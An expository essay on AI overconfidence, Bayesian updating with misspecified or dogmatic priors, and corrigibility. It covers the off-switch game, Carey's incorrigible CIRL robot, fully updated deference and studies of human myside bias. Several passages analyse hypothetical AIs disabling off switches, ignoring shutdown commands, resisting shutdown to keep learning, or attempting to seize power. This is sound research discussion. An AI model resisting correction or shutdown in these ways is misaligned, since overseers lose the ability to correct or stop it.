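AI safety researchers have disagreed about how far practical incentives would correct such faults in real systems. One online exchange began with the claim that overconfidence is a serious and neglected danger in early transformative AI, meaning the first systems that could change the world on a very large scale. People will probably use these systems to help build more powerful ones. A well-intentioned system might approve a disastrous design because it overrated its own ability to judge whether the design was safe.

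A critic replied that any system capable of such harm would notice its overconfidence after a few bad experiences and work out how to correct it. Building a superintelligence takes a lot of research, and a researcher has to learn from mistakes and keep deciding which ideas deserve more effort. A system that overrated all its ideas would keep wasting time on ones that fail. The critic also thought that general overconfidence would be very easy to fix, because the system could lower whatever confidence it was about to state.

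Others in the exchange doubted that success depends so heavily on calibration. They observed that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated, since calibration is only one useful skill and effort spent elsewhere may help more. The critic attributed this to selection effects. If a thousand people take long shots, the few who win become famous, and their confidence looks like a cause of their success. The critic also thought that successful people tend to be overconfident about particular subjects rather than everything.

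Part of the disagreement was about epistemic efficiency. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some subject, if you can't predict which way its errors will go, even if it is often wrong. A builder whose estimates are always about 20% too low is not efficient relative to a customer who knows this, because the customer can improve every estimate by raising it. A calibrated forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is not efficient either, because anyone who sees black clouds knows that her figure is too low that day.

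A system could become efficient on one type of question by collecting cases with known answers, measuring its own errors and correcting for them. One participant gave the example of predicting blood test results for patients with chest pain. Hospitals have records of many such cases, so a system could learn how far off its estimates tend to be and adjust the next one.

The same participant expected the method to fail in some areas. Reliable answers may be hard for the system to get. It may miss a group of unusual cases that a person would see on a graph, or it may never have checked its judgement on a subject that mattered little until the world changed. The critic accepted that a dangerous system might predict badly where data are scarce, but considered this a different problem from being overconfident about everything.

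Correcting a system's average confidence can hide overconfidence that remains on particular kinds of questions. Suppose a system says it is 90% sure of each of a thousand judgements. Of these, 950 concern routine programming, and it is right on 88% of them. The other 50 concern whether a new AI design is safe, and it is right on 40% of those. Overall it is right about 86% of the time, so lowering its confidence to 86% makes it well calibrated on average. But on the safety questions, it is still more than twice as confident as it should be.

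In this example, someone eventually finds out whether each judgement was right. With a safety judgement, people may not find out until after they have relied on the design, when the error may be impossible to undo. A system can learn from thousands of small programming mistakes, but it may get only one chance to judge whether its successor is safe. Practical incentives are therefore likely to remove general overconfidence from a system that learns from its results, but to do much less about the most harmful errors.

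The two sides also had different systems in mind. The critic saw little value in studying the weaknesses of the first AI capable of catastrophe, because systems with different weaknesses would soon follow, and more capable ones not long after. Defenders of the original claim replied that the first such systems might cause a catastrophe before better ones arrived, or might do a poor job of helping to build them. One defender estimated a chance of perhaps 30% that the first AIs capable of serious harm would be much worse than people at learning from a few examples.

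They also disagreed about how much can be learned from current models. Defenders of the claim thought that models were already overconfident and that training might be partly responsible. If developers reward every step of a successful attempt, including steps that contributed nothing, a model may learn to treat all its actions as correct. The critic replied that current models mostly do not keep learning during use, and expected systems that kept learning to correct themselves. That prediction is reasonable for tasks where mistakes become obvious, but it depends on the system recognising its mistakes, and research agents have often failed to use evidence they already had.

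### Whether poor updating makes a system safer

Some of the same researchers pointed out that overconfidence could also make a hostile AI less dangerous. Suppose a system plans to seize power in ten independent steps, all of which must work. It gives each step a 95% chance of success when the true figure is 80%. It will estimate that the whole plan has a 60% chance of success, when the true chance is about 11%. A well-calibrated system would recognize the low odds and wait, but the overconfident one might try, fail partway through and alert people to the danger.

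The effect of an error depends on what the system is trying to do and how many of its beliefs must be accurate. Errors tend to spoil a hostile plan with many steps, because it relies on many accurate beliefs, but a single false belief may be enough to cause an accident. If a well-meaning system wrongly believes that an experiment is safe, it does harm by carrying it out competently. Greater skill at everything else makes the harm worse, because people will trust the system with larger experiments.

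A failed attempt to seize power could also do a lot of damage before anyone stopped it. Overconfidence might make each attempt less likely to succeed but lead to more attempts. In the example, an overconfident system that requires at least an even chance of success would go ahead with a plan that fails nine times in ten, and several such systems could each try. It would be unwise to rely on hostile systems being reckless, particularly if the same fault makes helpful systems dangerous.

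Another proposal is to deliberately give an AI false beliefs. For example, a system that thinks its off switch does not work has no reason to stop people from using it. This could make the system safer as long as the belief lasts. But a more capable system will come across more evidence about the switch, such as wiring diagrams and reports of other machines being turned off. To keep the belief, it would need increasingly strange explanations for this evidence, such as a conspiracy to forge the reports. Its designers would then have a capable system that believed in a conspiracy and whose other behavior would be hard to predict.

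## What the mathematics of updating guarantees

An agent can protect a false belief with increasingly strange explanations only if its prior assigns those explanations enough probability. Statisticians have worked out fairly exactly when evidence overcomes a prior. Their theorems concern an agent that follows Bayes' rule perfectly, which no real person or machine does. If even that agent can stay wrong forever, no improvement in reasoning skill can guarantee that a system's beliefs will end up true.

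### When two forecasters come to agree

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two agents that start with different priors, watch the same stream of data and update by Bayes' rule. The agents' forecasts about the whole rest of the stream converge with probability one if their priors satisfy absolute continuity, which here means that both agents assign zero probability to exactly the same events. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, write that the agents must "agree on what events are possible". They can still disagree as much as they like about how probable those events are.

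Philosophers use results of this kind to answer the complaint that a prior is only a personal opinion. Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, describe the reply that people whose priors are similar enough will reach a consensus if they keep getting the same evidence, so the personal element is temporary.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates the theorem with a sceptic and an optimist who watch someone toss a coin. Before the first toss, the sceptic gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the optimist gives it 8/9. After n tosses with k heads, their forecasts for the next toss are

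$$\frac{k+1}{n+9} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+8}{n+9}$$

Each forecast is the share of heads among the real tosses plus nine imaginary ones. The sceptic imagines one head in those nine, and the optimist imagines eight. After n real tosses, their forecasts differ by 7/(n + 9), whatever the results. The gap starts at 78 percentage points and falls to about one point after 600 tosses.

The theorem guarantees that the two agents' forecasts about the entire future will eventually converge, but it puts no limit on how long this takes. These forecasts converge much more slowly than forecasts about the next toss. The usual measure is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two agents give to any event, however far ahead. In the lecture's simulation, that difference began at 0.99 and was still 0.23 after 600 tosses. By then the agents nearly agreed about the next toss, but they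 could still differ by 23 percentage points on whether the long-run share of heads would exceed some particular figure. By the lecture's approximation, the difference would take about 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01.

The proof tracks the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave in advance to the data so far. Each new observation multiplies this ratio by the ratio of their forecasts for that observation. If the condition holds, the product converges to a positive limit. This can happen only if the factors approach one, so the two forecasts for each new observation must become nearly equal. The rest of the proof extends this result from the next observation to the whole future.

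Two agents could agree and both be wrong. The theorem gives a result about truth only if one of the two "agents" is the process that generates the data. *Compatible Measures and Merging* states the theorem in a form that allows this, because the condition has to hold in only one direction. An agent's forecasts approach the true probabilities if the agent gives positive probability to everything that has a positive chance of happening. It can satisfy this condition by giving the correct hypothesis some initial weight, however small. If that weight is one in a million, twenty independent observations, each twice as likely under this hypothesis as under its rivals, bring it to about even odds.

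The condition fails more often than one might expect. QuantEcon notes that the theorem doesn't apply if the coin in the example has a fixed 65% chance of heads. Both agents spread their belief smoothly over infinitely many possible values, so each assigns zero probability to a long-run share of exactly 65%. They still learn the right value, but proving it requires a different theorem. But if one agent is certain that the coin has a 30% chance of heads and another is certain that it has a 70% chance, no number of tosses will bring them any closer, and the difference between their forecasts about the long run stays at its maximum of one.

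### A truth that is not on the list

Each of those two stubborn agents gives a prior of zero to everything except its favourite value. Like a technician who starts at exactly 100%, they can never change their minds, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, and zero times anything is zero. People rarely give zero to a serious possibility on purpose, and usually do so by leaving it out. A technician who considers only whether her pump works or has failed gives no weight to the possibility that someone fitted the gauge to the wrong pipe. If that is what happened, she will never reach the truth, even if she updates on every reading.

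Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, published in 1966, examines where such an agent ends up. Under certain conditions, its belief gathers on a particular set of the hypotheses it did consider. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for much richer collections of hypotheses, and show that the agent's belief gathers near the ones with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. For a true distribution p and a hypothesis q, the divergence is

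$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This divergence is the average amount, on a logarithmic scale, by which one observation favours the truth over the hypothesis. The smaller it is, the less surprising the actual data are, on average, under that hypothesis.

Suppose a coin really lands heads 60% of the time, and an agent considers only two hypotheses, 30% and 80%, which it thinks equally likely. The divergence is 0.19 for the 30% hypothesis and 0.10 for the 80% one. If 100 tosses give 60 heads, the odds in favour of 80% are

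$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{60} \times \left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{40} \approx 6{,}200$$

to 1. The agent is now 99.98% sure that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. After 1,000 tosses with the same share of heads, the odds would be about 10³⁸ to 1. The agent has made no error in its calculations, and more evidence makes it more confident in a false claim. A faster or more accurate reasoner with the same two hypotheses would get to the same place.

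A statistician would see from the data that neither hypothesis fits. If the coin had an 80% chance of heads, 100 tosses would give about 80 heads, and a result of 60 would be five standard deviations below the average. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with each other, so the agent will miss the poor fit unless it separately checks whether its best hypothesis predicts well. It then needs a way to come up with a new hypothesis.

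An agent's belief may also never settle. Berk shows that when several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the agent's belief need not converge to any stable division between them. For example, an agent might observe tosses of a fair coin but consider only two hypotheses, a 30% chance of heads and a 70% chance. Each head multiplies the odds for 70% by 7/3 and each tail divides them by the same amount, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been. After 10,000 tosses, the difference is typically around 100 in either direction, which gives odds of more than 10³⁶ to 1 for one of the hypotheses. But heads and tails will keep overtaking each other, so the agent will forever switch between being practically certain of one false hypothesis and practically certain of the other.

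An agent in this position looks highly responsive to evidence, because it has changed its mind completely and can state exactly why. An observer who judged it by whether it ever revises its views would rate it well.

### An ideal agent that never pulls the lever

In these examples the tosses arrive whatever the agent believes. But when an agent can act, it partly chooses its own evidence, and its beliefs affect what it sees next. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies agents that have a wrong model of their surroundings, choose an action each period and update on the result. These agents' actions do not always settle. When evidence depends on action, an agent can also stay wrong even if the truth was among its hypotheses from the beginning.

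The clearest demonstration uses AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, which includes the true one if the world is computable. It gives each environment some positive weight, with more weight for those that need only a short program. In each round it takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, counting later rewards for less. It then receives an observation and a reward, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

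The universal prior's weights depend on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. This hardly matters for an agent that only predicts, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that for an agent that also acts, the choice of language can drastically change its behavior.

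A small case shows why. An agent can pull one of two levers in each round, and it multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for every round it has to wait. Lever A pays 0.5 a round, so pulling it for ever is worth

$$0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9^2 \times 0.5 + \dots = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.9} = 5$$

Lever B in fact pays 1 a round, which would be worth 10. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that pulling B will end all reward for good, so it values B at 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and pulls A instead. Lever A pays 0.5, as the agent expected whether or not B is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is one and the agent still gives disaster a 90% chance. Every later round goes the same way. The agent never pulls B, even though it gave the truth a substantial prior of 10% and a single pull would have settled the question.

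The agent avoids B because it believes the mistake would be permanent. Suppose it instead believes there is a 90% chance that B is merely worthless. If B is worthless, the agent gets nothing this round and can return to A in the next, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 after discounting. Trying B is therefore worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05, slightly more than staying with A. The table compares the two beliefs and adds a more patient agent with a discount factor of 0.99.

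| What the agent thinks is 90% likely if it pulls B | Discount factor | Value of staying with A | Value of trying B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reward ends | 0.9 | 5 | 1 | A |
| All reward ends | 0.99 | 50 | 10 | A |
| B pays nothing, but A still works | 0.9 | 5 | 5.05 | B |
| B pays nothing, but A still works | 0.99 | 50 | 54.55 | B |

Patience makes an agent more willing to explore when it can recover from a mistake, but makes no difference when the agent expects to lose everything. Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts doesn't apply, because the agent thinks it will probably lose all its future reward by getting this evidence. Its caution may be reasonable. A walker who refuses to taste an unknown mushroom reasons the same way, and is usually right to. An observer can't tell from the agent's behavior whether it is right about lever B.

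Leike and Hutter set the same trap for AIXI. They start with any computable policy, a rule that fixes an action for every possible history. They then imagine an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once AIXI departs from it, an outcome they call hell. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. They give this environment a weight of ½ in AIXI's prior and the ordinary mixture of environments a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

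While AIXI follows the policy, hell and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same observations, so AIXI's belief in hell stays at 1/(1 + ε). If AIXI departs from the policy, hell gives no reward and the ordinary mixture gives at most 1, so AIXI's expected reward is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than ε. If ε is 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure of hell and follows any policy that it expects to earn more than 1% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because belief in hell can make AIXI conform to any ideology. The doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to a wider range of environment classes.

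An agent with such a prior can do worse than chance. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third digit right. AIXI will then also get a third of the digits right, while random guessing would get half on average.

AIXI still learns from what it sees, and its estimate of how well its own behaviour will turn out converges to the true value. But it can remain completely wrong about the actions it does not take. An engineer who audited such an agent's forecasts would find them excellent, because she could check only forecasts about the policy the agent was already following.

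It is less clear whether the dogmatic AIXI is an example of high capability without learning. Hutter and Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. This is close to capability as defined here. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But whatever prior the measure uses, some dogmatic version of AIXI with a different prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Most dogmatic agents would thus be incapable by any ordinary standard, even though they update perfectly and have unlimited computing power. However, the theorem holds for every computable policy, including very good ones. An AIXI that is dogmatic about a good policy for running a power station would run it well and adapt to every situation the policy provides for, but it would never find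 out whether departing from the policy is as bad as it expects.

One could object that nobody would choose such a prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the programming languages behind their examples are unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to accept a language only if a short program can translate between it and some standard language. That may not exclude much, because the upper bounds they calculate for the length of this program grow only with the complexity of the policy and of ε, and a policy such as "do nothing" is very simple. The choice of standard language would also need to be justified.

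The trap also can't work under some conditions. An agent that cares only about its next reward can't be deterred by endless punishment. And in environments where an agent can always get back to any situation it has left, a sufficiently far-sighted agent converges to the best behaviour. In real settings, an agent can often get back to where it was after a small decision, but seldom after a large one.

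Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. At each draw, the lever agent would have a 10% chance of treating B as safe. After 22 draws, it would have about a 90% chance of having pulled B and discovered its mistake. If B were fatal, the agent would have the same 90% chance of having destroyed all its future reward.

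A different method, BayesExp, makes an agent's average performance approach the best possible, whatever its prior. But the agent must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this performance standard by walking into a trap it can't escape and then doing as well as possible inside. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good standard would be. An agent may stay wrong forever if it never tests its fears, but testing all of them makes it dangerous. Which is worse depends on facts about the environment that the agent hasn't learned yet.

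### When the evidence concerns what people want

The lever agent knows what it wants and is unsure only about the levers. Designers could also make an agent unsure about what it should want and have it treat people's behaviour as evidence, so that its goal would depend on how it updates. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to the problem of Omohundro's chess robot, which has a reason to disable its off switch.

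The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know exactly what that is. It has an action in mind, and it can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to the human with 60% probability and −10 with 40%. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows whether the action is good, she will allow it if it is and stop it if it isn't, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best to wait and leave its off switch alone. If she presses the switch, the robot can infer that the action was bad for her, so being switched off is worth more than acting (0 rather than −10).

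Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that if the human always chooses what is better for her, waiting is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. They compare this result to Good's theorem, with the human's decision as the evidence.

The robot has no reason to defer if it is certain of the action's value. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake makes waiting worse. Suppose instead that the robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that the human misjudges the action with probability e, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 10(2p − 1), so as long as p is at least one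 half, the robot prefers to wait only if e is less than 1 − p. It defers to the human only if it expects her to make fewer mistakes than it would make by acting alone.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
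| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone and should not give the child an off switch. They model a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake, and find the same balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot that is too uncertain will ask the human too often to be of much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are boundedly rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

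Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated how useful the robot would be to a range of customers and found it most useful when its uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule prescribed given the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less helpful, and the loss of helpfulness grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Overconfidence makes the robot less willing to wait and therefore hard to correct. In this model, the best degree of deference comes from updating accurately about what people want.

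Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the proof needs assumptions a real system won't meet. One, which Good's theorem also requires, is that the agent is certain it will update correctly. Exact updating takes impractical amounts of computation on large problems, so real systems will at best approximate it. If there is any chance, however small, that the robot will update wrongly, then there is some situation in which it should refuse free evidence. An advanced agent would probably realise that its own machinery can fail, and the theorem would then not apply to it.

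Neth also questions whether the robot can be sure what the human said. In one of his examples, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the benefit to her could be anything from −10 to 90, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking her first is worth 40.5, so Rob asks. If Rob mishears yes as no, or no as yes, with probability m, asking is worth 40.5 − 41m. An error rate of just over 1.2% is therefore enough to make Rob book without asking. In the table above, too, the most confident robots gain the least from waiting, so small imperfections affect them first.

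Whether the robot defers also depends on what each side knows. The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that letting the two exchange a limited amount of information never lowers their expected payoff but can make the robot defer less. For example, if the human shares the private knowledge that made her worth consulting, the robot may have no further reason to consult her.

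### Carey's objection

All these arguments concern a robot whose prior includes the truth about what people want. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens when programmers get that prior wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a machine works for a person while learning what the person values.

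In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ describes the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot what to do, and a correctly programmed robot learns from this. But in 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says.

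The faulty robot may have a perfectly accurate belief about θ, but its instructions give it a reason to take the same action whatever it believes. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 over all cases. She can never gain more than 2, so on average she would be better off without the robot.

A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because a faulty robot expects to gain 54 by continuing and nothing by shutting down. If programmers instead hard-code it to obey, the human can order the safe action first and then a shutdown, which gives her 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. The hard-coded rule also fails if the robot can find a way to avoid every situation in which the command would reach it.

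Carey tries to repair this by changing the rewards. If the robot gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly equals what it would have expected from carrying on, the robot should be indifferent, but then even a slight advantage decides what it does. It allows the shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if it gains a little by doing so, for instance by using the button's parts for something else.

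One proposal has the robot test its own model before relying on it. The robot obeys for a trial period, checks how well it can predict the human's orders, and keeps deferring if it predicts badly. Carey gives a case in which this test fails. The human keeps choosing a better action over a worse one, but the robot can't tell them apart and records both under one name. It predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the worse action forever. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown command and never see evidence of its mistake.

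Errors of this general kind are common. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do, which requires a model of how people choose. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the standard models are well known to be wrong in most applications. Wrong models can lead to large errors about what people want, although better models reduce these errors. A serious programming error can ruin almost any safety method, so the objection isn't specific to machines that learn values. But it does weaken the hope that such machines would correct their builders' mistakes without dedicated code. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough for people to verify, that would work even if the prior and the reward function were badly wrong.

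### Fully updated deference

Even if programmers make no coding errors and the robot learns from people exactly as intended, it will eventually have learned all it can. It then loses its reason to defer to them, which was that it had more to learn. This is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains that Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised the problem in an argument with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-invented the off-switch game, leads the Center.

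A robot can start resisting being switched off long before it has finished learning what people want. Suppose it has three candidate accounts of what people want and thinks them equally likely. If it picks one and acts on it, the result is worth 10 if the account is correct and 0 if not, or 3.3 on average. If people switch it off and pursue what they want themselves, the result is worth 6 whichever account is correct. The robot would therefore rather be switched off than guess. But it could also stay on, watch people until it knows which account is correct, and only then act. That might be worth 9, allowing for the delay, so the robot resists being switched off now because it expects to know better later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had seen this weakness in their own model, where the human's decision is the only source of information. They wrote that a robot with other sources might disable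 its switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide.

If one of the three accounts is correct, people do better because the robot resisted. The danger arises when all three are wrong. The robot still expects 9, and its belief concentrates on whichever account is closest to people's actual behaviour, as in the coin example. People may run towards the switch in alarm, but the robot can treat this only as evidence about which of its three accounts is correct. Astral Codex Ten describes an imaginary AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and isn't sure which colour that is. It would seek people's opinions about colours, but no protest could teach it that people don't want the paperclips, because that possibility was not among those it considered.

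Making the robot believe that human behaviour can't settle the question, so that it never finishes learning, would remove its reason to consult people. It would act on the average of its candidate goals as if that average were its fixed goal. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* instead asks for an agent that accepts that its whole formula for learning from its programmers may be wrong. This doubt could not be one more uncertainty inside the formula, because the agent would then update on it like any other and eventually stop listening. Nobody in this debate has offered a formal version of such an agent.

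Defenders of value learning reply that the problem is a badly chosen prior. If the robot's prior gives some weight to what people actually want, then once the robot has learned enough, it refuses to be switched off only when switching it off would be a mistake. It also makes fewer mistakes as it becomes more capable. Some add that it is unreasonable to ask a rational agent to defer forever to people it can see are confused.

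Critics accept the reasoning but doubt that anyone can meet its condition. Giving weight to every computable set of preferences is easy to describe, but no machine could do the calculation. The builder would also have to decide which human actions count as evidence for which preferences, even though people are often mistaken about what is good for them. The off switch is meant for builders who can't solve these problems, since anyone who could would have little need for it.

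Despite their dispute, both sides agree that a value-learning agent will accept correction only on the questions its prior leaves open. On this view, greater capability makes the agent better at answering those questions but does not add any that its designers left out.

Defenders also make the more practical reply that full updating may be a long way off. Until then, a machine that is still uncertain would have reason to listen, and researchers could keep improving its model of people as they learned more about human psychology. This plan is reasonable while the machine can't foresee where its learning will lead, but once it can, it may already prefer its own future conclusions to the improvements its designers want to make.

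## Intelligence and biased reasoning in people

The theorems about updating describe ideal agents, so they can't establish whether more intelligent real minds change their views more readily. People are the only general intelligence that researchers have studied for long. More than a century ago, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have found few mental abilities that break this pattern, but fairness towards unwelcome evidence may be one.

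### Arguing for one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate evidence, think of arguments and test hypotheses in a way that favours the opinions one already has. In some studies, psychologists have people read about flawed experiments and measure how much more harshly they criticise the ones with unwelcome conclusions. In others, people write down arguments for and against a proposal, such as making students pay the full cost of university, and the researchers count how many more they produce for their own side.

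Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, review these studies and conclude that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence. People with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms of the flawed experiments, but they favoured welcome conclusions just as much as everyone else. More intelligent people thought of more arguments in total, but intelligence was much less related to how many they found against their own position. In several studies the correlation between ability and bias was zero. Their own survey of university students found myside bias on 15 issues (smokers, for example, were less likely to acknowledge the harm of second-hand smoke), and the more able students did not show a smaller bias on any of them.

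The bias can be large. In one experiment, some subjects read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. In this group, 78% said the United States should ban the car. Other subjects read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% said Germany should ban it. The gap was as large among subjects above the median in intelligence as among those below it. It is a loose measure of updating, though, because support for a ban depends on what people think governments should do as well as on how dangerous they think the car is.

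Intelligence helps more when people are warned to set their opinions aside. In a logic test, they might have to assume that everything people smoke is healthy, and then judge whether it follows that cigarettes are healthy. It does follow, and more intelligent people are better at saying so despite what they know about cigarettes. Stanovich and colleagues explain that more intelligent people are better able to override a belief, but without a warning they may be no better at recognising that they need to. The research agents that collected results and left them unused may have had a similar problem.

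*What intelligence tests miss*, a British Psychological Society article from the same research group, reports that several other biases are also quite independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of a question. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Someone who sees only one version has no hint that the wording or the number should make no difference. Other biases shrink with ability. A replication by Zhu and Feldman, reviewed by Peer Community in Registered Reports, found that people who are better with numbers are less affected by attribute framing, where a description such as "75% lean" makes meat sound better than "25% fat".

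Most of the myside studies used university students, who differ less in ability than the general population does. A narrow range makes any correlation look smaller. If ability and bias have a correlation of r in the population, and the spread of ability among students is a fraction u of the population's, the correlation among students will be

$$r_{\text{students}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

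provided that the relation is linear and equally noisy throughout. With a true correlation of −0.30 and half the usual spread, the students would show about −0.16. A narrow range could therefore hide much of a moderate relation, but it wouldn't normally reduce it to zero. Still, studies of students can't show whether people at the bottom of the range are more biased than those at the top.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

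Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, made the stronger claim that ability can make political bias worse. They tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then saw the results of one fictional study. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the figures, which in one version looked like this:

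| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the skin cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Most people see that more patients got better with the cream (223) than didn't (75), or than got better without it (107), and conclude that the cream works. But 75% of the patients who used it got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128), which suggests that the cream does harm. Another version swapped the column headings, so that the data suggested the cream helped. Two more used the same numbers for cities where crime went up or down, with and without a ban on concealed handguns.

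Participants only had to say what the study showed, so someone with good reasons to think that gun bans work could answer correctly and still keep that belief. The experiment therefore tests how people interpret evidence, not how much they change their beliefs in response.

The problem was hard, and 59% of all answers were wrong. People in the top tenth for numeracy were right 75% of the time in the skin-cream versions but only 57% of the time in the gun versions. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people whose politics matched the correct answer with people whose politics favoured the wrong one. The first group was more likely to be right, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and by 45 points among people with high numeracy.

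When the correct answer suited their politics, highly numerate people did better than less numerate people, by 21 percentage points among conservatives and 32 among liberals. When it didn't, the advantage was only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, neither clearly different from zero. Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people did the arithmetic only when they disliked the easy answer, and call this motivated numeracy. However, polarisation was 20 points greater among highly numerate people with a margin of error of 16, so the effect, if real, could be small.

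Kahan and colleagues also argue that this behaviour can be rational for the person. One voter's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but she can lose her friends' trust if she holds an opinion they reject. She is like the founder who had reason to refuse a free test because she valued her confidence in her venture. On this account, the bias should appear only where a belief has become a sign of loyalty to a group, which they say is rare. Americans do not divide along party lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example.

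### What the replications leave standing

Other researchers soon had trouble finding the effect. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people favoured congenial answers, but not that more numerate people did so more. Kahan objected, in correspondence published on Andrew Gelman's blog as *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), that their sample differed in size and in how numeracy and ideology varied within it. He thought it misleading to call such a study a failed replication. This is a fair complaint about small studies, because detecting an interaction between two traits takes far more data than detecting a simple difference between groups.

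Larger studies did not fully reproduce the effect either. Persson and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance for *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). According to Yu and Opfer, the study had 3,000 participants and found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration. They reported a motivated numeracy effect, but not the most striking part of the original claim, greater polarisation among highly numerate people.

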